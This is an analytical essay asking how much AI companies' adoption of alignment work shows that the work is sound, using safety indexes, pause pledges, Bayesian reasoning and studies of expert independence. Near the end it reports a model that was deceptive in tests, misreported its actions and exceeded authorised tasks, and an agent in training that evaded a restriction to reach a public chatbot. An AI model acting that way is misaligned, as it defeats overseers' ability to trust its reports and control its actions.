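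In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories that had not published the framework they had promised: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a policy for AI that runs on its devices. That left 12 of the 20 signatories with what METR counts as a published framework for severe risks. Voluntary promises to governments evidently influence companies, but less than the desire to sell better chatbots does.

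The governments also had some ties to the originators' network. Christiano left Anthropic's Trust in 2024 to become head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. David Krueger, an alignment researcher, was a founding research director at its British counterpart. So the community developed the idea, a company with community origins tried it first, and governments that employed some of the community's members asked other companies to copy it. Ministers were still free to refuse, and they had their own reasons to want a summit to produce results. Their support is some evidence that frameworks seemed sensible to outsiders, but it doesn't show that Microsoft or Amazon came to that view independently.

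A company that publishes a framework only because a government expects one would probably keep it vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the commitments in twelve companies' policies were often too vague for anyone to predict what the company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already used by any of its competitors would score 54%, triple the median of about 18%.

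### Promises to pause

Laws are now replacing the summits as the main pressure on companies. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all address how developers manage severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, and that the other four had no framework.

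The same assessment found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a dangerous threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

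The difficulty of keeping each commitment helps to explain which ones survived. Testing models and documenting the results takes staff time, and the new laws increasingly require it. Stopping work on a model while competitors continue could lose a company its market position. Three of the four companies that weakened their pledges have origins in the AI safety community, so a founder's early concern about AI did not protect the commitment to stop, which was the hardest to keep.

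The change can reasonably be defended on the grounds that the world may be no safer if a careful company pauses alone and a careless one takes the lead. But METR had proposed frameworks as a signal of how a company would behave when continuing was dangerous, and a promise that depends on competitors is a much weaker signal.

### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, long after he began warning about AI and funding safety research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, became xAI's safety adviser when it launched. Despite these ties to the AI safety community, xAI did not start with an established group of alignment researchers.

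xAI formally adopted much of what the AI safety community recommends. It signed the Seoul commitments and published a draft framework in time for METR's March 2025 count. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They wrote that xAI's framework named nobody with authority to make decisions, and that no procedure linked a breach of its thresholds to the decision to release a model. They also criticised the company over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to create sexual images of children on a large scale. Preventing such a basic failure of content safety does not require any view about superintelligence.

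xAI shows that a founder's worry about AI risk isn't enough to make a company adopt safety practices, though one case can't establish what does. Besides worried founders, DeepMind and Anthropic had founders who did alignment research and could hire and defend a team. If community origins affect a company's conduct, they may do so mainly through such researchers, and less through the leader's beliefs.

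### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published its latest grades in July 2026. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, gathered up to 3 June. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the results. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Company | Community origins | Score | Overall grade | Current harms | Existential safety | Safety framework |
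|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | No | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | No | 0.88 | D- | C- | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D- | C- | F | No |
| xAI | Mixed | 0.65 | F | F | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | D- | F | No |
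| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

The three companies with community origins average 2.32, compared with 0.77 for the five without them. If origins had nothing to do with the ranking, these three would have a 1 in 84 chance of taking the top three places. The pattern is weaker if xAI counts as a fourth company with community origins, because a random ordering would then place the four at least this high, judged by the sum of their ranks, about 6% of the time.

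The evidence is weaker than these odds suggest, because nine companies are a very small sample and they differ in many other ways. The top three are also among the richest developers and have some of the most capable models, so they have more staff to run safety tests and more reason to run them. Wealth does not fully explain the scores, since Meta is also rich and scores well below Google DeepMind. But the difference in wealth makes the comparison with a much smaller company such as Mistral less meaningful. Microsoft and Amazon have no grades, because the index concentrates on companies with the most capable models.

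A company's openness also affects its ranking. Answering the institute's survey is one of the indicators, and the only five companies that answered hold the top five places. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and has trouble telling a company with poor safety from one that discloses little.

The grading also has a potential conflict of interest, because Jaan Tallinn co-founded the institute that organises it and owns a large stake in Anthropic, which came first. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. They gave Anthropic a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and criticised its "questionable military engagements". xAI received an F even though Musk had donated to the institute. Simple favouritism is therefore an unlikely explanation for the ranking.

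Shared standards are a more plausible source of bias. The institute chose the indicators, which include support for outside safety research and endorsement of an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence. Existential safety is an entire area of the index, although the institute notes that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. A company started by people from the AI safety community will naturally do more of what that community thinks important. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* relays Mistral's related objection that the index did not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify.

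The grades for current harms offer a partial check because they draw on tests from other organisations, including Stanford University. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only one step behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind on current harms, but every company without community origins fails in existential safety. The overall gap therefore probably reflects partly how fully a company has adopted the community's priorities, and only partly how its present models behave. However, the reviewers also counted lawsuits, safety incidents and military work under current harms, so these grades don't measure model behaviour alone.

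Meta's record suggests that a company's origins do not fix its safety ranking. United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert* lists Meta's grade in the 2024 index as an F, below xAI's D-. By the summer of 2026, Meta had risen to a D+ and xAI had fallen to an F. The institute has changed its indicators and panel, so the grades aren't exactly comparable, but Meta did move ahead of xAI. The reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed framework and with beginning to engage with the most serious risks. Meta improved without a founder from the AI safety community, though new laws were approaching.

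### Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic

Google and Amazon both began investing in Anthropic in 2023. One could read their investments as an endorsement of a company that presents itself as the safe AI lab.

Commercial reasons are enough to explain why Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. Both run large cloud businesses that rent computing power to Anthropic and sell access to its Claude models to their own customers. Some of the money they invested comes back to them as revenue, and their stakes in Anthropic have become far more valuable as it has grown. An investor with no opinion about alignment would have had the same reasons to invest. Microsoft made a similar investment in OpenAI.

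Google and Amazon accepted shares in Anthropic without ordinary voting rights, even though the company's trustees can choose most of its directors. This shows that they did not expect Anthropic's commitment to safety to ruin their investment, but it does not show that they valued the research that this structure protects.

Alignment work may still have contributed to the price investors paid. Training on human preferences makes Claude more helpful, and businesses will pay for a model that follows instructions and rarely embarrasses them. To that extent, the investors were paying for alignment research that had already improved a product. Their investment does not show that they also valued research into whether a future model might deceive its developers, which could be very important and still earn nothing for years. A large grant from Amazon for that research, with no shares or cloud contract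 in return, would be much better evidence that Amazon valued it.

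## How much adoption by related companies proves

Meta's use of RLHF is better evidence than Anthropic's that the method works, because Anthropic's Dario Amodei helped develop it, while Meta could easily have rejected it.

According to the argument from shared origins, the believers who founded or financed DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have adopted alignment work whether or not it does what its researchers claim. An outsider can therefore learn little from their adoption about whether the work succeeds.

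The Bayes factor is a way to measure how little. It is the number of times likelier an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false:

Bayes factor = P(company adopts, if the work is sound) / P(company adopts, if it is unsound)

To update a belief, one multiplies its odds by this factor. Suppose an outsider gives alignment work a 25% chance of being sound, or odds of 1 to 3. An observation with a factor of 3 would raise the odds to even, or 50%, while one with a factor of 1 would leave them unchanged.

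A company whose founders are convinced that the work is sound might adopt it with a probability of 0.95 if it is sound and 0.90 if it is not. Adoption then multiplies the outsider's odds that the work is sound by about 1.06, which raises the outsider's probability from 25% to 26%. The founders may be honest and have excellent reasons for their belief, but they formed it before the company existed, so the company's adoption adds almost nothing to those reasons.

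### Goldman on experts who agree

Three companies have these origins, but their three weak endorsements may not add up to a strong one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman explained why in *Experts* (2001), which asks how a novice who can't assess the technical arguments should choose between experts who disagree. An obvious method is to count the experts on each side.

Goldman's objection was the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own word, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as he is. He proved this with a short piece of probability. If experts X and Y both believe a claim H, the Bayes factor for their agreement is the product of two ratios:

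[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)]

The first ratio measures how strongly X's opinion alone supports H, and the second measures how much Y's agreement adds. If Y always copies X, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so his agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if he agrees with X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

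Y's agreement does count if he would have been more likely to notice that H was false. Goldman described two ways this can happen. Y might reach his belief separately, for example through his own experiment. Or he might listen to X's reasons, think of objections X had missed, and agree only after finding that the objections fail.

The second way matters a great deal here because most people who work on alignment have learned from the same authors. An engineer who read about RLHF in the 2017 paper can still form a partly independent judgment by trying it on a new model, provided she would have reported a failure, whereas an employee who accepts the method because she trusts the company's founders has not judged it independently.

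Goldman did not think novices should assume by default that experts are independent. Two people in one field often get their views from the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. *Superintelligence* could have been a shared source of Sam Altman's and Elon Musk's views.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that people choose whom to follow. If a careful engineer examines several laboratories and then decides to trust the researchers at one of them completely, her later agreement with them is automatic, but her choice is some evidence that they are trustworthy. That would give some weight to the choices of the many people who joined Anthropic after comparing it with its competitors, provided they compared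 the quality of the research and not salaries or share prices.

The philosopher Zach Barnett offers a simpler test, which is to ask whether one should have expected the agreement in advance. If an observer could have predicted with certainty that two thinkers would agree, their shared belief is no stronger as evidence than one of their beliefs alone. In 2021 almost anyone who knew Anthropic's founders could have predicted that the company would pay for alignment research. It would have been much riskier to predict that year that Meta would train its models with RLHF.

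### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a company with no prior commitment adopts alignment work with probability 0.6 if the work is sound and 0.2 if it is not. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. One adoption would have a Bayes factor of 3 in favor of the work being sound, and three independent adoptions would have a factor of 3 × 3 × 3, or 27.

Suppose there is an even chance that the three companies all followed a single decision. If the work is sound, the probability that all three adopt it is half of 0.6 plus half of 0.6³, or 0.408. If it is unsound, the probability is half of 0.2 plus half of 0.2³, or 0.104. Adoption by all three is therefore about 3.9 times as likely if the work is sound (0.408/0.104).

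| Chance that the three followed one decision | All adopt, if sound | All adopt, if unsound | Bayes factor | A 25% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.216 | 0.008 | 27 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.254 | 0.027 | 9.4 | 76% |
| 50% | 0.408 | 0.104 | 3.9 | 57% |
| 100% | 0.600 | 0.200 | 3 | 50% |

Even a 10% chance that the companies shared one decision reduces the factor by about two-thirds. Three companies deciding independently would all adopt unsound work only 0.8% of the time, while three companies sharing one decision would do so 20% of the time. If all three have adopted unsound work, a shared mistake is much more likely than three separate ones. An outsider can rely on the number of adopters only if they are nearly certain that the companies decided separately.

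These companies had no prior commitment. If the founders were already convinced, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, three adoptions would have a combined factor of only about 1.18, even if the companies were independent. It would take 21 such companies to provide as much evidence as one uncommitted company with a factor of 3. Shared origins therefore weaken the evidence both because each company was likely to adopt the work anyway and because the companies influenced one another.

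A defender of the field could fairly say that 0.95 and 0.90 are too high, because a founder who fears AI does not automatically build a safety programme, as Musk's record at xAI shows. But the factor depends on the ratio of the two numbers. If xAI neglected alignment work for reasons unrelated to its quality, convinced founders are less likely to adopt the work whether or not it is sound, and their adoption is still weak evidence that it is. The defender would need to show that believers are noticeably more likely to reject bad alignment research than good.

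### How funders can bias an honest field

A funder can produce agreement among researchers by choosing whom to support, even if the researchers don't copy each other. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs that doctors once gave to prevent heart attacks.

Many cardiologists thought that drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats would save lives, because an irregular heartbeat precedes most heart attacks. A cautious group at Harvard tested the drugs by recording whether patients died, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead measured whether heartbeats became more regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies financed the quicker studies. When Winkle later found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts.

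Researchers funded by the companies published more, wrote textbooks and sat on government panels, and their method became standard. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Morganroth had held the same views before the companies paid him, so he could honestly say that their money had not changed his mind.

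Holman and Bruner then built a computer model to check whether selection alone could have this effect. It simulates 20 researchers who choose between two treatments, one that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 45% of the time. In each round:

1. Each researcher tests the treatment he currently thinks is better, shares the results with his contacts, and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule.
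2. Each researcher's method has its own bias, so some methods make the worse treatment look better.
3. A company that sells the worse treatment pays for extra trials by anyone whose method flatters it enough.
4. Occasionally a researcher leaves. The replacement learns a method from one of the others, most probably from one who runs many trials.

The simulated researchers are honest, and funding never affects how they weigh evidence. Even so, small amounts of company funding made the group significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger amounts reduced the likelihood further. When all the researchers began with the same method, the funding did no harm because the company could not choose among them by method.

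An independent funder that rewarded the most productive researchers made the group less accurate, because the company's money had helped make the researchers it favoured more productive. The independent funder improved the group's accuracy only when it ignored the trials the company had paid for.

Open Philanthropy did something similar in AI safety, with a different motive. It set out to build a field of people researching how to reduce the risks, and the people most eager to do that already took the risks seriously. With its funding, they could publish, hire and train newcomers. A later donor who judges applicants by their publications will tend to choose the same people, as the independent funder did in the model. So even if all alignment researchers are honest, their broad agreement that advanced AI is dangerous is weaker evidence than it looks.

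The comparison with drug companies is limited because those companies profited if the field reached the wrong answer, while a donor who fears AI gains nothing from useless safety research. Funders' choice of researchers also probably affects beliefs about the danger more than it affects experimental results. For example, choosing who studies a simulated robot doesn't determine whether the robot can do a backflip.

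Selection hasn't made the researchers unanimous either. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with experts in the field. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is an AI with the wrong goals taking control, but more of them opposed the standard views than the interviewers had expected. The image of a guru and his followers therefore describes the field poorly. But funders can select between views only where researchers disagree, so this disagreement doesn't rule out selection by funders.

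A more worrying difference is that cardiologists had a decisive test, a trial in which they could count how many patients died. Several company-funded researchers helped lead that trial, which exposed the drugs' harm. Alignment researchers can test today's models, but they have no equivalent trial for a system much more capable than its supervisors, so a mistake about such systems could go uncorrected for longer.

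### The Ahmed study

Sociologists and other scholars of the AI safety community have mostly studied its culture rather than its calculations. The best-known study is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge.

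Ahmed and colleagues examined four areas of the AI safety community's activity: web forums and career advice, attempts to forecast AI, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography. According to this later paper, they found that close networks and shared jargon gave a small group great influence, that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation, and that its members risked all thinking alike.

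Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, finds the forums and decides to work on AI risk. She takes a job at a company that builds language models, and in the evenings she reads safety papers posted by other members. If she later tells an outsider that alignment is important, her opinion has come through the same books and forums as her colleagues' opinions. Goldman warned about common sources like these. She may still have tested the ideas for herself, but the study cannot show how many people like her do.

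Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself. Their findings would look much the same whether or not the community's claims are true. Other fields, such as cardiology, also have jargon, prizes and famous textbooks. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields.

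Where the search started could also have affected the results. In a podcast interview (Overthink, *Episode 101*), Ahmed said the group started with the FTX Future Fund when it looked for people who do AI safety work. A search that starts with one donor's grants will find a well-connected community more easily than it will find researchers with no connection to that donor.

The paper's reviewers were not fully independent either. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Ahmed and the editors of the journal issue that included the paper. The editors had gathered papers about power in AI that were having trouble finding a publisher, and the contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors said they wanted to resist pressure in computing not to criticise the community. That is understandable, but reviewers who share an author's critical outlook are less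 likely to notice what it misses, so Goldman's argument applies to the field's critics as much as to its supporters.

Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors used Future Fund money to get a semester free of teaching, and thought of it as an ordinary grant without looking into the ideas behind it. This complicates the picture of a closed circle. These professors made the field bigger, but their presence doesn't show that they were persuaded by its ideas. But a professor who doesn't care about the community's beliefs has less reason to protect them, so her results may be more independent than a committed member's.

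The isolation was partly the field's own choice. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions avoided academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code under which researchers would document their work, publish the materials behind it and let outsiders challenge it. Outsiders could then check results themselves and would not need to care as much about a researcher's personal ties.

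### Replies to the argument

A claim's origins do not make it false. If an adoption has a Bayes factor of 1, it leaves the odds unchanged, so rejecting RLHF because its inventors' colleagues liked it would be as bad a mistake as accepting it for that reason. Origins matter much less when a reader can repeat the experiment, as other researchers have often done with RLHF, than when she has to take somebody's word for the result.

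*Whose Safety?* (2026) describes an insular community with overlapping funding networks, whose idea of catastrophic harm shaped the companies' safety frameworks without democratic deliberation. It also relays an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the field's ideas descend partly from eugenics. These criticisms could be very important in deciding whose interests a framework protects. But whether a robot hides a mess to earn its reward doesn't depend on the politics of the people who predicted it would.

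Torres, who spent ten years in this movement and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all came directly out of it, and that profit explains at most half of why they exist. This account fits Shane Legg and Dario Amodei better than Demis Hassabis, who seems to have wanted to build intelligent machines before he met the community. If Torres is right, the companies' early support for safety research was even more predictable than it looks, which would make it weaker evidence for the research, though not evidence against it.

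A more ambitious reply is that the believers founded companies and funded research because they saw a real problem before other people did, and that people who are right early are likely to know each other. Goldman gives this reply some support, because he thought past predictions may be the best evidence a novice can get. Most people can't calculate when the next eclipse will occur, but they can check an astronomer's prediction by looking up on the day, and an astronomer who is repeatedly right must know something they don't.

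Some of the field's warnings can now be checked. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned about systems that would earn their reward by hiding a mess instead of cleaning it up. Ten years later, OpenAI found that one of its models was not always honest with users about what it had done. The two behaviours are not identical, but the finding gives readers who dismissed the 2016 paper as science fiction a reason to take it more seriously.

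The record should also include predictions that have not come true. In 2015 Scott Alexander feared a hard takeoff lasting weeks or months. Language models have instead improved over several years while millions of people used them. He could still be right about later systems, but progress so far has been closer to the slower path he thought less dangerous.

Unlike astronomers, who can't cause an eclipse, AI forecasters can help bring about what they predict. Legg predicted human-level AI and then co-founded a company to build it, and Altman's fear of AI helped lead him to start OpenAI. If powerful AI arrives early partly because of their work, its arrival is weaker evidence of their foresight. A good record of predicting problems also does not show that the same people can solve them.

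Companies can also abandon work that fails, so how long they keep using a piece of research should be some evidence that it is sound. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of dropping sound research and a 20% chance of dropping unsound research. After five years it would still have 77% of its sound projects and 33% of its unsound ones, so survival would have a Bayes factor of about 2.4, which is stronger evidence than the original decision to adopt.

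However, the calculation holds only if the company can tell sound methods from unsound ones. Customers complain within days if a chatbot ignores instructions, but if a method would fail only with a superhuman system, no one may notice for years. In that case, the company will keep sound and unsound methods at the same rate.

The field's own members sometimes withdraw support from its work. MIRI turned from technical research to policy, and Good Ventures stopped funding MIRI. People inside the community disagree about both decisions, so these cases don't show that believers always withdraw support from the right projects.

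The last reply is that most of these companies' employees and later investors came from outside the AI safety community. If a physicist or an engineer joins an alignment team, looks for mistakes and finds that the methods work, that is new evidence, even if the team's founders hired her. But people who thought the work worthless were less likely to apply. Investors are more independent of the community, but investing mainly shows that they expected a profit. The newcomers' opinions are most useful on claims they have tested and could have criticised without losing their jobs.

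### Two costly choices

Publishing a policy or employing a few alignment researchers costs a rich company very little. An expensive choice is harder to explain as habit or public relations, but it is mainly evidence that the company believes in the work. People can make great sacrifices for a mistaken belief, so the choice is evidence that the work is sound only if the company had good information about it and would have acted differently if the work had been poor.

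In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its main safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate. The pledge required no sacrifice until the time came to pause. Keeping it would have put Anthropic at a serious disadvantage if its models had outgrown its safeguards while OpenAI and Google continued development.

The removal is only slight evidence that Anthropic's conviction was weaker than the pledge suggested. The company's leaders say that safety depends on careful developers staying at the frontier, and someone who sincerely believed this could remove the pledge for the sake of safety. The removal still counts as some evidence because someone who cared mainly about market share would also remove the pledge, and would probably be more eager to do so.

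Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge is also mild evidence that people who knew the current methods well did not expect them to be reliably adequate. If the company had been confident that good safeguards would be ready in time for each new model, it could have kept the pledge with almost no effect on its plans. Companies give up this kind of promise when they think they might have to keep it. Those people might also have thought that the methods would work but that nobody could prove it to the standard the policy required.

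OpenAI, by contrast, said on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

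OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra even though the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. The article calls the decision a rare case of a large developer abandoning a release over safety. The launch was days or weeks away, so OpenAI had already paid for most of the work.

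It is hard to say how much money OpenAI lost. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, relaying CNBC, notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and said more models would follow soon. Customers could also keep using the existing Astra. If a better model arrived by the end of the year, OpenAI might have lost only a few months' advantage over its competitors.

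OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Two of its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and an experimental model had gained access to an Australian health database. Another accident soon after a launch could have brought lawsuits and stricter laws. The faults also made the model a worse product, because a business that pays an AI agent to test its software needs to know whether the agent ran the tests. A company moderately concerned about catastrophic risk and strongly concerned about its customers might well have made the same decision.

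Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains the technical difficulty. Jain said the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. But a model that keeps going may also do so when it should stop and ask for permission. OpenAI had made the model more persistent without making it reliably respect its limits.

OpenAI cancelled the release because of its test results, which suggests that its managers thought the tests measured something real. That is some evidence that the tests are sound, but the results count against OpenAI's training methods. They show that the training had not kept the model honest and within its authorised limits, and that it had worked less well on this model than on its less capable predecessor, which is the pattern that worries alignment researchers.

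OpenAI ran these tests itself, so outsiders have to trust its account. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provides some independent support. According to Mint, the institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. This finding is about GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, but it suggests that OpenAI's safety team did not make up the problem with authorisation.

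OpenAI made a potentially bigger sacrifice in the same month. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had better precautions. A halt in training can delay every later model, while a cancelled release affects only one. But OpenAI stopped after an accident, when continuing would have been hard to defend, so the halt is weaker evidence of its conviction than a similar decision in a quiet month would have been.

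Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the AI safety community, weakened a promise, while OpenAI, whose ties had loosened, cancelled a product. These two decisions don't show that community origins make no difference. Anthropic changed a rule about a future situation, whereas OpenAI responded to faults it had already found, and Anthropic might also have cancelled a model with the same test results. OpenAI also still had ties to the community, since Paul Christiano joined its board's safety and security committee that September.

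### The cases compared

In the table, independence means how free a company was to reject the work and how little the people who developed it influenced the company's decision. The ratings are rough judgements based on each company's history.

| Case | Founders' prior ties | First money | What it adopted | Commercial benefit | Cost borne | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Strong for Legg; little sign for Hassabis | Mostly Thiel; Tallinn joined later | Safety team, RLHF, framework | High for RLHF; low for long-term research | Small team; years of talks about control | Low; Google's later support is somewhat freer |
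| OpenAI | Musk and Altman feared AI; Musk funded safety research | Musk and other donors; Open Philanthropy from 2017 | Alignment team, RLHF, framework | High for RLHF; low for long-term research | Research spending; one release cancelled | Low in 2017; somewhat higher after 2023 |
| Anthropic | Strong | Tallinn, then Bankman-Fried | Alignment research, RLHF, the first framework | High for RLHF; a reputation for safety | Research spending; pledge to pause withdrawn | Very low |
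| xAI | Musk's warnings and donations | Musk and other private investors | Framework, outside adviser | Low | Little visible | Low |
| Meta | None before its founding | Commercial investors | RLHF, then a framework | High for RLHF; low for the framework | More than 1.4 million human comparisons | High for RLHF; low for the framework |
| Microsoft and Amazon | None | Commercial investors | Training on human preferences, then frameworks | High for training; low for frameworks | Little visible | Moderate for training; low for frameworks |

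Meta was the most independent adopter, but the method it chose was also one of the most profitable. Anthropic has paid for research with no obvious customer, but its founders wanted to do that kind of research before they started the company.

No company in the table combines high independence, a large cost and little commercial benefit. Such a company might resemble Meta in having no founders or donors from the AI safety community, and it might spend heavily for years on detecting deception in models that its customers already liked. If its researchers published their failures, and it kept funding the work because the successful methods found problems that other tests had missed, neither friendship nor profit would easily explain its support.
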